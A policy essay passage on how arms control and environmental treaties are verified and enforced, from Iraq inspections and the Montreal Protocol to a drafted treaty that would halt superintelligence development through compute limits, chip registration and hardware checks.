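Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Even so, it blocked inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of a security service that both guarded him and hid weapons work. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether particular inspections would put the regime in danger. The United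 States took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

This explains Saddam's behavior well, but Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to accept. Inspectors returned in November 2002, even entered a presidential palace, and had found no active weapons programs when the United States invaded four months later. Some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

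Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because the same factories could make airliners or bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, but Britain refused to let them in. The head of its navy worried that they would see the "bareness of the cupboard," and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. The United States likewise didn't want Japan to learn how weak American defenses in the Philippines were.

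The British navy's spies could count ships but were much worse at estimating their weight. The navy had said that any large excess in a ship's weight "would be readily detected" without inspection. But Dodge describes how Germany, under a separate agreement with Britain, declared that the battleship *Bismarck* weighed 35,000 tons when it weighed 41,700. Britain learned the truth only after it had sunk the ship. A German cruiser, the *Admiral Hipper*, was about 45 percent over its declared weight.

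The theory fits the timing of the first limits on missiles in the Cold War. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks produced an agreement in 1972, after spy satellites had made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. The INF Treaty fits too, because the agreement followed a less intrusive inspection plan. But Gorbachev had also come to power by then. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and a leader who wanted an agreement less might have believed the generals. The evidence doesn't show how much the new plan and the new leader each contributed to the agreement.

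### When political upheaval helps

Vaynman (2026) has identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. In her book *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval, such as a new leader or mass protests, makes a country's rivals less sure what it will do. Most theories instead treat uncertainty as a cause of conflict.

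Uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. If two countries trusted each other enough to manage without a written agreement and one becomes less predictable, the other may want a formal deal with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. If two countries saw no point in negotiating because they expected each other to cheat and one then appears to change, a deal may seem worth trying, but only with strict inspections in case the change isn't real.

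To illustrate the second case with invented numbers, suppose that a deal with an honest rival is worth 10, and that strict inspections prevent any loss from a dishonest one but subtract 3 either way. A government that sees a 10 percent chance that the rival is honest expects to lose 2 from the deal, so it declines. If an upheaval raises that chance to 50 percent, the government expects to gain 2, so it can accept the deal without knowing whether the rival is honest.

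Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In 1987, the Americans were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had noted that Reagan was in trouble at home after the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

Trump was in a somewhat similar position when he went to Shenzhen, since his party had just lost control of Congress. The summit produced no arms control treaty, but that doesn't refute Vaynman, who claims only that upheaval makes such treaties more likely.

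Upheaval can also end agreements, which is a harder problem for her argument. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses under one new president and the nuclear deal with Iran under another. A rival that signs during a period of change has to consider that the next change might end the agreement.

### Whether treaties restrain only the honest side

Dodge, who writes for a think tank skeptical of arms control, thinks the United States would probably be safer without such treaties, at least as it has usually handled them. She argues that democracies follow the rules and even avoid projects that might violate the spirit of a treaty, while authoritarian governments ignore rules that become inconvenient. In her view, leaders who have praised an agreement to voters also hesitate to admit that the other side is breaking it.

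Her best evidence is about what happens after someone detects a breach. In the 1920s, Allied inspectors could go almost anywhere in Germany, and they found violations of the peace treaty, but Britain and France did little about them. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the missile defense treaty. The United States took two years to declare it a violation, and the Soviet Union took another four to admit it, by which time Gorbachev was changing the country anyway. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains less about these cases, in which monitoring found the violations but the response failed.

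Dodge also draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who thought that arms control was either impossible or unimportant, because enemies who need it are too hostile to agree and countries friendly enough to agree don't need it. Perkovich replies that agreements and better relations can reinforce each other. He also disputes the view that the United States has been honest about treaties. Russia has tended to cheat on them, but the United States has tended to withdraw while the other side was complying, as it did with the missile defense treaty and the Iran deal. A country deciding whether to disarm has reason to fear both cheating and withdrawal.

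Inspected limits seem to have restrained both sides, not only the honest one. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. The evidence from New START is less clear. When it took effect in 2011, Russia was already slightly below the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, while the United States had about 1,800, so at first the United States had to make larger cuts. Russia's count then rose to almost 1,800 in 2016 before falling to 1,444 by the 2018 deadline, a drop that is difficult to explain without the treaty.

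The sceptics are right, however, that a treaty works badly when nobody has decided in advance how to respond to a breach. Dodge wants Congress to require each administration to list the likely violations of a treaty, and the consequences it would impose, before the Senate approves the treaty. She acknowledges that one president can't bind the next. But even a list that a later president could ignore would give a rival some idea of what might happen if it cheated, which the INF Treaty never did.

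## The ozone treaty and its trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From the start, its text penalized countries that stayed outside by barring members from trading in these chemicals with them. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But the treaty faced much easier conditions than an arms agreement does, so its design may not be the only reason it succeeded.

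The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift up and destroy the ozone. A country that gave up CFCs on its own paid the full cost but shared the benefit with the whole world. Its companies could also lose customers to foreign competitors that kept using them.

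### What the treaty required and offered

The first version required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Members soon tightened it to a complete phase-out, which developed countries reached by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

A panel of experts from the affected industries advised on each deadline. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) describes how this encouraged invention. Once the panel had identified a workable substitute, members could ban the old chemical, so a company that developed one could expect a market for it. The cuts were also permanent, so investors didn't have to worry that demand for substitutes would vanish after a few years.

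The limits covered each country's consumption as well as its production. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*), so a country couldn't meet its target by closing its own factories and buying the same chemicals abroad.

The trade ban covered the chemicals themselves and products that contained them. Without it, a manufacturer could have moved to a country outside the treaty and kept selling to its old customers. Negotiators had also planned to ban products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts found that this was not feasible. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Such exceptions are common in treaties that restrict trade with outsiders, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions*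 (2023) from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organization.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators too. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand its production and at first resisted joining. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years, and in 1990 members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the added cost of switching. Barrett reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

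A committee of ten countries reviews the cases of members that fall behind, and members can report themselves. The members as a whole can then offer the country help, issue a warning or suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including its trading rights. In 1995 Russia, whose economy had collapsed, admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted where it could sell the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Because Russia received both help and a penalty, it is hard to tell which one worked.

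### How the trade ban changes a country's choice

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of members matters. It uses a formula of Barrett's that appears in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021). Suppose 101 identical countries again face the prisoners' dilemma, this time over giving up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 12 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all of them do it, each gains 202 and pays 12. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 10 if it stays out, because it would pay 12 and get back only 2 from its own effort.

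With the trade ban added, members and non-members can't trade with each other. Each country loses 0.5 for every country it can no longer trade with.

| Other countries that have joined | Trade lost by joining | Trade lost by staying out | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 10 | −40 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | −10 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | +20 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | +40 |

The last column subtracts the cost of 10 from the trade that joining saves. With 80 other members, for example, joining saves 40 − 10 = 30 in trade and costs 10, for a net gain of 20. A country stays out if fewer than 60 others have joined and joins if more than 60 have. Once every country has joined, one that left would save 10 and lose 50 in trade.

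The trade ban turns the prisoners' dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country wants to do what most of the others do. This helps but doesn't guarantee success. Someone still has to get enough countries to join at the same time, because a treaty with 20 members would lose them all. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared problem produces, at best, a coordination game.

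The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Early members therefore didn't risk cutting themselves off from most of the market. Real countries also differ in size, and losing access to American and European buyers mattered far more than losing access to the same number of small countries. As more countries joined, the market left for non-members kept shrinking.

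A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders might expect them to back down. Barrett thinks the threat was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to stop production from moving to non-members. That meets Gan's condition for a believable threat. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the restrictions.

### The CFC-11 breach

The trade ban targets countries that stay out of the treaty. It does less about members that break the rules, which became a problem after 2012 with CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2010.

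In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast as in the previous ten years. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons a year, or roughly a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those leaks should shrink over time, so somebody was probably making more of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which meant the source was in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

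The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. That July, it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues narrowed down the location. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. The scientists used computer models of the weather to work out where that air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase. There weren't enough stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

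China sent inspectors to foam companies and shut down illegal producers, though it said the operations it found were far too small to explain the emissions. Its actions seem to have worked. Worldwide emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to around their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China also dropped sharply. The other members never formally found China in breach or restricted its trade.

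The case is encouraging in some ways. As with the nuclear tests banned in 1963, the evidence crossed borders, so scientists could collect it without China's permission. The companies were also breaking Chinese law, and there's no public evidence that the government had ordered the production, so it could stop them without giving up a policy of its own. But about six years passed between the start of the increase and the discovery of where most of it came from. The extra emissions probably set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but detection that slow would be useless against a breach that could succeed within months.

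### Why Kyoto couldn't hold Canada

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was as binding as the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it and promised a 6 percent cut, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above that target.

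Policy Exchange quotes the Canadian government as declaring in 2009 that the world was "turning the page on Kyoto." In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, so it left the treaty before its target period ended. Canada faced no penalty, and its environment minister estimated that leaving saved the country about 14 billion Canadian dollars in emission allowances.

Kyoto had a penalty on paper. A country that emitted 100 tons too much was supposed to make an extra 130 tons of cuts in the next period. But as Barrett points out, the country also had to agree to its target for that next period. It could insist on a target generous enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse to take part. The treaty also required an amendment to make any such penalty binding, and an amendment would have applied only to countries that ratified it.

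The other members could also suspend an offender's right to trade emission allowances. This penalty didn't depend on the offender punishing itself, but suspending a large seller would have raised prices for buyers, and suspending a large buyer would have lowered them for sellers, so some compliant countries would have opposed it either way.

Barrett compares this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal and allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs. The EU chose products such as Florida oranges, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida would be very important. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. As the injured party, the EU had a reason to impose the penalty, and it could aim it at the United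 States alone.

Apart from Canada, which did not take part for the whole period, all 36 countries with binding Kyoto targets formally met them. Some did so by buying allowances from countries such as Ukraine, whose emissions had collapsed along with its economy after 1990, so the purchases did nothing for the climate. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-depleting chemicals that also warm the planet, had reduced greenhouse gases four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

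### Whether treaties need penalties

Most countries keep most of their treaties, usually without having to be punished. In *On Compliance* (1993) and other work, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, states fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or officials to carry it out, or because social and economic changes take time. They therefore favored clarifying the rules, helping struggling countries and making everyone's conduct more visible over imposing sanctions, which are expensive and in practice can be used only by strong countries, mostly against weak ones.

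Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is high but disputed the explanation. They imagined a school board member who has cut the money for music rehearsals. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to break.

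They argue that a shallow treaty needs little threat to hold, because a country gains little by breaking it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to make it hold. But even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

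Oil pollution at sea is a good real example. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it wouldn't mix with oil. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Port inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the required equipment, and ports could detain ships that didn't, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

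Chayes and Chayes could reasonably reply that the change made violations visible, which is one of their remedies. Downs and colleagues agree that visibility was critical, but doubt that it would have been enough if ports couldn't turn ships away. This case and Russia's late exit from CFCs both partly fit each theory.

Arms control is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. They dismiss the missile limits of the 1970s as shallow, because the two superpowers mostly agreed to do what they were already planning. But the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles and had no penalty in its text. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was changing so much by then that nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test against the cases that fit it worst.

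They also apply the argument to the Montreal Protocol, citing 1994 research, some of it by Barrett, that suggested the original treaty mostly wrote down cuts countries were already willing to make. Most of the early cuts came before the treaty was ratified. Barrett later gave the treaty much more credit, and the two judgments may be compatible. Promising to halve CFC use was fairly easy for countries that had already begun to reduce it. Ending it everywhere, including in India and China, required much deeper cuts, and the fund and the trade ban mattered most for those.

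### What the numbers on enforcement show

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reported a more systematic test, based on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, five were worded too vaguely to classify, and ten named a specific penalty or procedure. Downs and his colleagues gave each agreement separate scores for enforcement and depth, and estimated depth from how far members' behavior had changed since the agreement was signed.

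The agreements that changed behavior most also tended to have the strongest enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two rose together perfectly.

This doesn't show that enforcement caused the change. Governments that already intend to make large cuts may ask for penalties so that other countries can't take advantage of their cuts. A third factor could also produce both the cuts and the penalties. If a cheap substitute appears, for instance, countries can make deep cuts and accept harsh penalties because they don't expect to suffer them. The depth score, which Downs himself calls "admittedly crude," compares behavior before and after the agreement, so it includes changes that new technology or a recession would have brought anyway.

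The sample is also limited because it leaves out agreements that never took effect and those the United States didn't sign, and it contains no arms treaties. The enforcement score measures only what governments wrote down, though they can also threaten each other without writing anything. Counting how often penalties were imposed wouldn't help, because a penalty that nobody uses may be either irrelevant or a perfect deterrent. A clean test would compare deep agreements that differed only in whether they had penalties, but Downs admits that hardly any such pairs exist.

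Downs also compared two ways negotiators can start an agreement. Fourteen of the fifty agreements started with weak promises and tried to include nearly everyone, in the hope that members would later agree to more. Seven started with a smaller group and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement of the second kind changed behavior more, and membership in these seven grew by 308 percent on average. Nearly a third of the weak, inclusive agreements achieved nothing. These are small numbers, and Downs warns that starting small may not work in security, where the countries left out can matter most.

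Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much larger review in 2022 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They searched for every study that had measured the effects of international treaties, found 224, and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones.

| Field | Did treaties generally have their intended effects? |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Yes, consistently |
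| Environment | Mostly not |
| Human rights | Mostly not |
| Humanitarian law | Mostly not |
| Maritime affairs | Mostly not |
| Security | Mostly not |

Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties more effective. They also concluded that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal, and less through slow legal processes. This second conclusion partly supports Chayes and Chayes, although the finding on enforcement favors their critics.

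An average like this can hide large differences between treaties. The Montreal Protocol clearly had an effect, while many other environmental treaties asked for little. The review also depends on which treaties researchers chose to study, and on comparisons between countries that joined and countries that didn't, which may have differed from the start. Security treaties are especially hard to evaluate this way, because a treaty that prevents an arms race may also change how outsiders behave. The review gives good reason to doubt that a treaty will work merely because it is binding, but it is weaker evidence that adding a penalty to a particular treaty would make it work.

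### How far the comparison with AI goes

Members of an AI treaty could similarly use the supply of advanced chips to put pressure on countries that stayed out. But several things that made the ozone treaty work would be missing.

The most important factor was the availability of substitutes. By the time countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, the big American producers were already developing replacements for CFCs, which gave companies such as DuPont a reason to lobby for the treaty. Barrett notes that the firms making the old chemicals were also the best placed to make the new ones. Customers could still buy refrigerators that worked. An AI company asked to stop at a certain level of capability might sell narrower or safer systems, but these wouldn't quite replace the most capable system available if that is what customers want.

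The costs and benefits of protecting the ozone layer were also unusually clear. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the danger was easy to explain, scientific agreement was strong, and the benefits outweighed the costs for most countries, so much so that some influential governments had reason to act alone. Governments agree much less about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe.

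Countries also could not use CFCs to gain a military advantage over one another. In the example with 101 countries, a country gained 10 by staying out and could lose at most 50 in trade. A country that valued staying out at 60, because it might win a decisive lead, would stay out even after all the others had joined. Members could raise the penalty by cutting off more trade, but that would hurt them too, and Barrett warns that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. Two great powers that depend on each other's goods might doubt that either would carry out such a threat for long.

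The number of countries in an agreement matters less than what each could gain by cheating. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett showed that for some problems even three countries can't sustain full cooperation, while for others two hundred can. So the fact that only a few countries can build the most advanced AI may help less than it might seem.

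## A drafted treaty to halt superintelligence

No existing AI agreement between governments limits how capable a system may become. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, written on the assumption that the two countries will not trust each other. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using the AI they already have.

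Scher and colleagues say many of their numbers are guesses that negotiators would have to revise. They borrowed most of the treaty's mechanisms from earlier agreements, and they point out that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work.

| Part of the draft | Main precedents the drafters cite |
|---|---|
| Limits on training | The 1974 cap on underground nuclear tests; the 1922 limits on warships |
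| Registering and gathering chips | Lists of missile sites under the 1991 START treaty; declarations of chemical weapons factories |
| Watching chip factories and sales | Inspectors at missile factories under the INF Treaty; nuclear export controls |
| Monitoring how chips are used | Cameras and seals at nuclear sites |
| Restricting research | American secrecy law on nuclear weapons; jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists |
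| Inspections on demand | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Answering a breach | The UN Charter; sanctions and attacks on Iran and Iraq |
| Withdrawal | The Chemical Weapons Convention; the Outer Space Treaty; sanctions on North Korea |

### How much training the draft allows

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft treaty bases its limits on the total number used in training.

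| Computing used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban's training limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. Companies could keep running those models but couldn't use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

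Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tried to turn its own thresholds into tests. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take, so two hostile governments could at least agree on whether a planned run was legal.

But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone with 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week. A single invention can also reduce the amount suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of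 ordinary progress.

### Limits on research

The draft therefore restricts research too, which is probably its most radical demand. Governments would ban or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips or new ways to make them. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Developers whose training runs fell between the two thresholds could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

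The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. Courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments could also pay them to do other work. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up a center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

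A small secret project would still be hard to find, because it might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Each government would set up its own agency to police researchers, but nobody could count on that agency to expose a secret project run by its own government. The government could also supervise foreign inspectors' interviews with researchers, and few would speak freely with an official in the room. Outsiders might have to wait for a defector, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons program.

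But the research ban could help even if some governments cheated. Most companies and universities would probably obey it, and new ideas would spread more slowly without open publication. If the ban slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.3 (an invented figure), the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take more than 17 years instead of four.

### Finding the chips

Each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it at a site open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and large data centers could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into shared buildings. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

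| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This timetable fits the danger well because, except at the very largest sites, authorities would register each cluster at about the time it could finish a banned run.

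The treaty gives countries 120 days to find, register and gather every cluster, but the drafters' detailed plan expects the search for the smallest ones to take two years. A country that tried in good faith to comply could therefore be in breach for more than a year and a half, and its rival would have trouble telling whether it was slow or cheating. Nobody would know how many chips were still missing, whereas inspectors could track declared chemical weapons that were destroyed late.

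Large sites are easy to find. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 10,000 of them needs as much as a town, and satellites can see the power lines. Inspectors could also visit other places that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminum smelters, to make sure they aren't data centers. Sixteen H100s use only about as much power as 16 homes, so to find groups that small, governments would need sales records, informers and payments to owners who came forward. The sales records are incomplete, because smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues.

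New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered site. Taiwan would find it hard to sign a treaty alongside China because its status is disputed, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

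### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can run an old model or train a new one, so inspectors need to know which the chips are doing, preferably without seeing customers' data or copying the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator records every job its chips do. Inspectors then repeat parts of some jobs in a separate data center that both sides trust, to check the record. If the recorded jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, there wasn't enough left for a banned training run.

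The records would have to be nearly complete. A data center with 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run in 28 hours, about 4 percent of a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the center's computing that month to rule one out. At a center with 100,000 of these chips, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent.

A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so slow connections would rule out large training runs and leave ordinary services working. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Better methods of training across scattered sites would make the limit less effective, which is one reason the draft bans research on those methods.

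The table combines their assessment with that of Baker and colleagues, who outlined the six ways of verifying rules on large AI projects.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Available now |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites or projects | Available now, but reliability is unclear |
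| Slow connections between groups of chips | That large training runs are impractical | Needs minor changes to equipment |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs development |
| Sensors that measure power use | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs development |
| Security features inside chips | The most detailed record of what a chip did | Needs development, and perhaps new chips |

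Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are among the most ambitious devices. Each AI chip would have a secure processor next to it, inside a case that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared, or control which other chips it could connect to. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features inside chips, and expected that features able to withstand a hostile government would take another two to five years.

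Until such devices are ready, the draft relies on inspectors at the data centers. This has a precedent in private industry, where the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. If the treaty's technical staff can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off. That rule is safe but could be very expensive.

Combining several imperfect methods raises the chance of detection. Suppose that intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower programs each have a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49 percent. That is above the 32 percent that deterred cheating in Gan's table, but below the 63 percent needed when a successful breakout was worth 5. Adding the three hardware methods, at 20 percent each, would raise the chance to about 74 percent.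 The 20 percent figures are invented, and the methods aren't fully independent. For example, a government that frightened its scientists into silence would weaken both interviews and whistleblower programs.

Baker and colleagues also had larger projects in mind, involving thousands of chips for several months. The draft's limit is so low that 10,000 chips would exceed it in little more than a day, so their fairly hopeful conclusions may not apply to the draft.

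Monitoring would also expose secrets. For runs between the two thresholds, a developer would have to let the treaty's staff examine all its code and training data under supervision. The draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. Some such compromise is probably unavoidable, given the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat good reason to do so at a military site.

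In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much by themselves, so their draft concentrated on monitoring training. That assumption holds up less well now that developers have released much more capable models. If a model can do a large share of AI research, inspectors also have to check what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than monitoring training.

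### Inspections on demand

A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, an idea Scher and colleagues took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The draft instead requires an Executive Council to approve each inspection unanimously. At first the Council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

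If both agree, the accused country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, compared with up to five days under the chemical treaty. It also gets a say in who the inspectors are, and it doesn't have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The veto may be necessary to get both governments to sign, because neither is likely to let others order inspectors into its military bases. With the veto in place, each would depend heavily on its own spies and satellites. To help them, the draft bans deliberate concealment, gives both governments everything the treaty's technical staff learn, and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. Using the veto would also be a warning sign, though not a reliable one, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s showed.

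### Answering a breach

Under the draft, a country that suspects cheating first asks for an explanation, which the other side must provide within five days. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up chips. But the Council acts by consensus, and the draft doesn't take away an accused member's vote. If either China or the United States cheated, the other would have to respond without the Council's approval.

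Sanctions are the mildest response. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sanctions also take time to work, and a government that expected to win a permanent lead might accept a few years of economic harm.

Cutting off the supply of chips is more targeted. Members of the treaty couldn't normally sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to outsiders. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, this gives most countries a strong reason to join. A cutoff is a weaker answer to a breakout, because the offender's existing chips would keep working for a few years. It would also worry China much more than the United States, since American companies and their partners control most of the supply. Each use of this threat would give China more reason to build its own supply chain, which it is already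 doing.

Another option is to build the response into the chips. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval, or switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Finke describes similar proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. A shutdown could take effect almost at once, without killing anyone, and it would work against either country. The victim of a breach would also lose very little by using it, which makes the threat more believable.

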